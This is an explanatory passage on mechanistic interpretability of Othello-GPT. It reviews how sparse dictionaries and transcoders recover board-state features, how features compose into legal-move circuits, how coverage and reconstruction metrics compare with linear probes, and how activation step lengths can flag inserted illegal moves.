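He and colleagues say that they selected cases with a clean structure and don't claim to explain the whole network. They don't trace a legal-move feature back to the board in any of their examples, so their circuits cover how the network computes the board and what determines where its attention heads attend, but not how the network turns the board into moves.

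The dictionaries are also much less sparse than the method ideally requires. About 75% of the 1,024 features in each dictionary were never active in a test on 50,000 inputs, which leaves roughly 256 in use. According to Anthropic, about 60 to 100 features are active at once on average, depending on the dictionary. The average feature in use is therefore active in a quarter to two fifths of positions.

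The density of these dictionaries makes the feature labels less reliable. The 2,048 board states used to interpret a feature are less than 1% of the states in which a typical feature would be active, out of a set of 1.2 million. Anthropic warns that features in such dictionaries tend to have several meanings at low activations. A feature might clearly mean "C3 is theirs" when it is very active and something else when it is weak, but it would have the same label in the attribution both times. Anthropic suggests testing the labels with measures much like precision and recall.

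He and colleagues think that they set the sparsity penalty α too low. They also note that Othello boards naturally require many features, since dozens of squares have a definite state at every move. A stronger penalty would make the circuits easier to read but could leave more of each activation unexplained. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work on language models in which removing the unexplained part severely disrupted the model.

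### A legal move in a 6×6 network

Newer dictionaries can avoid the problem of fixed gates inside the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an ordinary SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They use transcoders instead, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features. An earlier feature u then contributes

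wᵤ (e·dᵤ)

to the input of a transcoder feature that reads direction e. Only the strength wᵤ depends on the game. The term in brackets depends only on the weights and is the same in every game.

The circuit runs through the transcoder instead of the MLP, so it is useful only if the transcoder is a good substitute. Results are mixed. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three language models, but transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs for the MLP's output in tests on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Even a transcoder with accurate outputs could compute them differently from the MLP it replaces.

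One researcher used transcoders and attention dictionaries to trace a legal-move prediction in a 6×6 Othello network. The network has three layers, 128 dimensions and about 600,000 parameters, and its top choice is legal 99.3% of the time. The researcher started from the score for a corner, A0, and worked backwards through the features with the strongest connecting weights.

One branch leads to a feature for A0 empty, A1 theirs and A2 mine. Another leads to a feature for the same pattern down the column, with A0 empty, B0 theirs and C0 mine. Both feed into a feature that is active whenever A0 is a legal move, and features for an occupied A0 inhibit that feature. The pattern features look very much like the ANDs in the rules, and the legal-move feature like the OR that combines them.

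The feature for "A0 is legal" then activates another feature that strongly lowers A0's score. The researcher found similar inhibitory features for other squares. These features resemble the pattern neurons in layer 7 of the original network, which also lower the scores of the moves they detect. The inhibitory features are inactive before the final move of the game, when only one move is legal. This fits the idea that they even out the probabilities among the legal moves.

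This trace covers the step that He and colleagues' examples leave out, but it is weaker evidence in one respect because the search used only weights and could connect two features that are rarely active in the same position. The search also kept only the strongest positive and negative connection at most steps, which makes the tree look simpler than the full computation. The researcher proposes activation patching as the next test.

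### Testing features by changing them

Zhang changed individual transcoder features in a different 6×6 network but did not trace circuits across its layers. In one experiment, he swapped the activations of two layer 0 features that detect different latest moves. The combined probability of the moves that should have become illegal fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that should have become legal rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

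The change is remarkably complete, given that the encoding of the real move was still in the residual stream. Later layers evidently relied much more on the MLP's version of the latest move. This may help explain why the original network has latest-move detectors, which otherwise seem to repeat information already in the encoding.

An edit in layer 4 worked less completely. Zhang switched off nine features related to the owner of one disc. The probability of the one move that was legal only on the altered board rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but the probability of the two moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%. Similar edits in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Either later layers restored the information or other features still carried it.

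All of these experiments used positions from a single game, so they show what these features can do in particular cases rather than how the network usually works. They also test a feature's effect on the final prediction but do not identify the features and heads in between.

Attribution graphs could fill this gap. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced them for language models, replacing the MLPs with a more interpretable approximation and graphing how its features contribute to one another. Zhang thinks his network can't yet be traced completely because so few features in the last layer have a clear description. The network kept 99.5% accuracy when he removed all but 800 of that layer's transcoder features, but only two of the 800 matched a rule with an F1 above 0.99.

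That threshold is strict, and 494 of the 800 features had an F1 above 0.9. But Zhang found that most of the looser matches in this layer needed deep decision trees that people can't easily understand. A graph could therefore connect these features correctly but explain little about how the network computes legal moves.

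## How much of the board sparse dictionaries recover

When a dictionary feature has no clear description, the dictionary may have failed, or the feature may be a part of the computation that people find hard to describe. These two cases are hard to tell apart in language models because nobody has a full list of the properties that the model represents. Part of that list is known for Othello-GPT, because a program can replay any game to get the true state of all 64 squares, and probes show that the network represents nearly all of them. Researchers can therefore train a dictionary without labels and count how many squares it recovers.

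### Scoring one feature

Suppose we are testing whether a feature detects "D4 is mine". D4 is mine in 400 of 1,000 positions. The feature is active in 300 of those 400 and in 15 of the other 600. By the measures used earlier for neurons, it has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.84.

Another common score is the AUROC. This is the probability that the feature is more active in a random position where D4 is mine than in a random position where it isn't, with ties counting as half. A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the feature always has the same strength when it is active, its AUROC is

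(1 + 0.75 − 0.025) / 2 ≈ 0.86

where 0.025 is the share of false alarms (15/600). The AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it is strict about missed cases. A feature that is inactive in more than a fifth of the positions with the property can't score above 0.9, even if it is always right when active.

### Nine states out of 180

An early experiment used this stricter standard. The researchers trained a network with the same architecture as the original on 640,000 games, then trained linear probes on its residual stream after layer 6 (in their numbering). Of the 192 probe directions, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9, and the other 12 belonged to the four centre squares. The researchers then trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on the same layer and counted a state as found if at least one feature had an AUROC above 0.9 for it.

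The dictionary found nine of the 180 states, all about whether a square was empty. The best score for a disc's owner was 0.86 for a corner and 0.83 for any other square. Empty squares and corner discs are easier to detect because the move list shows directly which squares are empty and a corner disc never flips. Repeating the training with ten random seeds mostly produced detectors for corners and for squares near the centre. Later, the researchers tried earlier layers and gave the dictionary separate weights for reading and writing, which raised the number of states found to 33.

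This is consistent with He and colleagues' statement that dictionary learning finds all the types of feature known from probing, because one good example is enough to establish a type. Their feature L1A626 detects who owns the disc on F1, but that doesn't show that their dictionaries have such a feature for every other square. They give examples of each type but don't report how many squares the features cover. The early experiment would nearly support the same statement, since its dictionaries had features for empty squares and, with some seeds, for the owners of corner discs. Its evidence for legal-move features was weaker, because several candidates tracked whether the square was empty instead.

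The two studies also examined different activations. The owner features that He and colleagues found come from the outputs of single layers in the middle of the network, while the early experiment began with the whole residual stream at a late layer. He and colleagues labelled features from the boards that activated them most strongly, which can identify a precise detector but can't show how many cases the detector misses.

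### Rebuilding the whole board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) replaced the single cutoff with two graded scores. They trained more than 500 dictionaries, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the original network's residual stream after layer 5. For each of the 64 squares, the scores cover whether it is mine and whether it is theirs (128 properties in total), but not whether it is empty.

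For coverage, they find the feature with the highest F1 for each property g and average these best scores over the set of properties G:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(feature i, g)

A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has its own perfect detector.

Board reconstruction uses the features together. In 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues label each feature with every property that holds in at least 95% of the positions where it is active. In another 1,000 games, they predict a property whenever any feature with that label is active, and calculate the F1 for each board. The D4 feature in the example would just qualify for a label, and the quarter of cases it misses wouldn't lower the F1 if other features covered them.

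| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best dictionary, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network has the same architecture but untrained weights. Its low reconstruction score shows that the dictionaries depend on what the network has learned and can't recover the board from the tokens alone.

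Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to features that respond to several squares at once. A feature for "C4 is mine and D4 is theirs" detects both states precisely, but it misses every position in which only one of them holds. It therefore raises the reconstruction score much more than the coverage score. The best dictionaries seem to contain almost the whole board, but often without a separate feature for each combination of square and owner.

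The coverage of 0.52 is probably also too low because of how it is averaged. Cao and colleagues, who use the same evaluation suite, point out that the suite divides by 192 properties when it computes coverage, although the 64 for empty squares are masked and add nothing. Coverage then can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the published figure has this problem, the average F1 over the 128 scored properties is 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above that limit, so it can't come from the same calculation, and the table alone doesn't show whether the 0.52 does.

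The result for the random network suggests that the correction is right. A given square is mine in roughly a quarter of positions and theirs in about another quarter. For either property, a feature that is active in every position would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.4. Almost any dictionary should have a feature that does at least this well, yet the random network's coverage is only 0.27, which is what 0.4 becomes when the sum is divided by 192 instead of 128. The fairer comparison is therefore probably 0.78 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the probe, against a baseline of about 0.4 for features that are always active.

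Karvonen and colleagues also compared four ways of training dictionaries. The standard method penalises the sum of the feature strengths. A gated dictionary computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. The third method, p-annealing, raises each strength in the penalty to a power p, which falls from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty gets closer to counting active features. The fourth combines gating with p-annealing. Annealing made standard dictionaries about as good as gated ones, and dictionaries with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096. None of the methods matched the probes.

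### Why single squares are hard to find

Poor training explains part of the early result. That network's predictions were illegal about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and its probes misclassified 10% of squares. The dictionary left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. It was trained on about 21 million positions, counting repeats, while Karvonen and colleagues used 300 million. A follow-up using the same set-up found that several other ways of enforcing sparsity worked significantly better.

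But another team reported very similar results from dictionaries of various sizes trained on the original network at layer 6, so the weak network can't be the main cause. Better training also doesn't explain why Karvonen and colleagues' best dictionaries reconstruct the board so much better than their single features detect it.

The sparsity penalty could cause this gap. Bloom, commenting on the early experiment, argued that a dictionary may learn "A and B" and "A and not B" in place of A, even if the network represents A by itself. A simple case shows why. Suppose C4 and D4 are both occupied, and the network stores their owners in two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. A dictionary could describe them in two ways:

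| | One feature per square and owner | One feature per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed | 4 | 4 |
| Active at once | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Best F1 for "C4 is mine" | 1 | 0.67 |
| Best AUROC for "C4 is mine" | 1 | 0.75 |

The last two rows assume that all four combinations are equally common. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, and the combinations need no extra features. They also reduce the penalty by about 30%, so training favours them. Counting single-square detectors would then turn up none above 0.9, although the dictionary encodes the owner of each disc exactly. Penalising the number of active features would still favour the combinations, because they use one active feature instead of two.

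Larger groups reduce the penalty further but soon need too many features. A group of four occupied squares needs 16 features, one for each combination of owners, while representing the squares separately needs only eight. We therefore expect features for small groups, and for larger groups that are especially common in play. In the early experiment, for example, one feature was strongly active when five particular squares in a line all had white discs, and more weakly active when the five squares in the neighbouring line did. Captures often produce such runs.

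Othello boards also need many active features at once, which makes them hard to describe sparsely. Karvonen and colleagues found that the standard penalty made the rebuilt activations about 20% too small in Othello, compared with about 2% in chess, although they note that differences in the networks or the data could also account for this. However, the dictionaries Cao and colleagues compared had about 219 active features per position, or more than three per square. That would be enough for each square to have its own feature, so a shortage of active features can't be the whole explanation.

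It is also possible that the dictionaries are accurate and the network doesn't use single squares as its units at this depth. The neurons that detect legal moves in layers 4 to 6 respond to whole board patterns, and their outputs are part of the stream that the dictionaries have to rebuild. In the follow-up to the early experiment, a dictionary on layer 3 had up to 30 good single-square detectors, more than three times as many as the first dictionary found at layer 6. Probe accuracy rises with depth, so the later layers still encode the board, but they may store it together with more complicated properties.

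When Nanda and colleagues edited one square's probe direction, the predictions changed as expected. This shows that the direction affects later layers, but not that the network treats it as a separate unit. If every feature involving "C4 is mine" pointed partly in the same direction, a probe would find that shared direction, and an edit along it would affect all of those features together.

We would expect low coverage with high reconstruction if the sparsity penalty favored combinations of squares, but also if the network really used them. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a dictionary on artificial activations made by adding up the probe directions for the squares of real boards, so that single squares are the units by construction. If the dictionary still learned combinations, the penalty would be enough to explain them. If it recovered the single squares, the combinations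 found in Othello-GPT would more likely come from the network.

### Do dictionaries reveal stable discs?

Dictionaries might also find properties that nobody thought to probe for. Du, Hong and colleagues suggest in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) that they found one, "tile stability", which means that no later move can flip a disc. Stability matters a great deal in strategic play, so it would be surprising to find it in a network that has seen only random games.

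Their labels don't measure stability, however, because they ignore disc colour. They mark an occupied square as stable if it is a corner, an edge square next to a stable square, or an inner square with eight stable neighbours. If A0 is black, A1 is white and A2 is empty, they mark A1 as stable, even though Black can play A2 and flip it at once. An edge square gets the label whenever an unbroken row of occupied squares connects it to a corner, which the network can detect without using the colour of any disc.

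The scores look very much like those of corner detectors. In layer 1 (their layer 2), one feature has these AUROCs along the bottom edge:

| Square | H0 | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The corner H0 counts as stable whenever it is occupied, so a detector for a disc on H0 would predict stability best there. Each step along the edge adds another square that has to be occupied, so a disc on the corner predicts stability less well for squares farther away. Another feature has the same pattern around A7.

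Another feature, in layer 3, scores above 0.8 for 26 different squares. It could be responding to how full the edges are or to how late it is in the game, since most discs that count as stable appear late. Du and colleagues don't compare the features with the move number, but they acknowledge that the supposed stability features may be made up of simpler corner and edge features, and that the results vary between training runs. A much better test would compare discs that are safe with discs that aren't, while keeping the same squares occupied.

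Du and colleagues also conclude that dictionaries give clearer and more robust insights than linear probes. But their maps for the two methods measure different things. The dictionary map counts the squares that the best features detect, while the probe map counts MLP neurons whose weights align with the probe directions. The probe map is more scattered, but this may reflect the neurons more than the probes.

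### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues use dictionaries in a way that doesn't require any feature to have a meaning. They take a legal game and replace one move with an illegal one, leaving the other moves unchanged. The new move is on an occupied square, on an empty square where it captures nothing, or on a square that would be legal only for the opponent. They then measure how far the activation zₜ after layer 5 moves between one position and the next:

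dₜ = |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Step lengths are expressed relative to the average for legal games at the same move number, to allow for changes over the game. Unusually short steps count as a sign of an illegal move. The final score compares the average for the four steps starting at the suspected move with the average for the four steps before it.

Applied directly to the residual stream, this score distinguishes an illegal move from a legal replacement in the same game with an AUROC of about 0.68. It works better for illegal moves to empty squares, which capture nothing (about 0.76), than for moves to occupied squares (about 0.60). A linear probe trained on labelled examples reaches 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the step length measures.

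Cao and colleagues then measured the steps between lists of feature strengths instead, using eight dictionary designs with 8,192 features each. Four designs came from Karvonen and colleagues. Two others keep only a fixed number of the most active features, either at each position or on average over a batch, and the last two compare the activation with a set of learned prototypes. The gated dictionary did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Several others also did better than the residual stream, but some did not.

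With default settings, the designs would have had between 33 and 1,808 active features per position. To make the comparison fairer, Cao and colleagues chose versions with between 184 and 260. Board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so a dictionary's design clearly matters even when sparsity is similar. The dictionaries also differed in other ways, including their training data, as five were trained on the raw activations and three on rescaled ones.

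Choosing the best of eight designs on one set of 500 games slightly inflates the winner's score. When Cao and colleagues used the trained probe to compare legal moves with other legal moves in these games, the uncertainty was about ±0.03, so the gain of 0.07 is probably real.

Distances between feature strengths separate legal from illegal moves better than distances in the residual stream, even though the dictionary calculates its features from the activation alone and so adds no information. This may be because inactive features stay at zero when the activation changes slightly, which removes some noise. Cao and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they don't identify the features, heads or neurons that make the steps shorter. The steps might be shorter because the network fails to update its board after an impossible move, for example, or because it updates the board normally and changes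 something else less than usual.

The test also uses illegal moves that the researchers inserted, so it doesn't explain why the network sometimes predicts an illegal move itself. The score uses the three moves after the replacement, and part of the signal may come from these moves, because they are from the original game and may no longer be legal on the altered board. The legal replacements have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser extent. To connect the signal to the computation, researchers would have to find which features change less than usual, then edit them to see whether this alters the network's representation of the board or its predictions.
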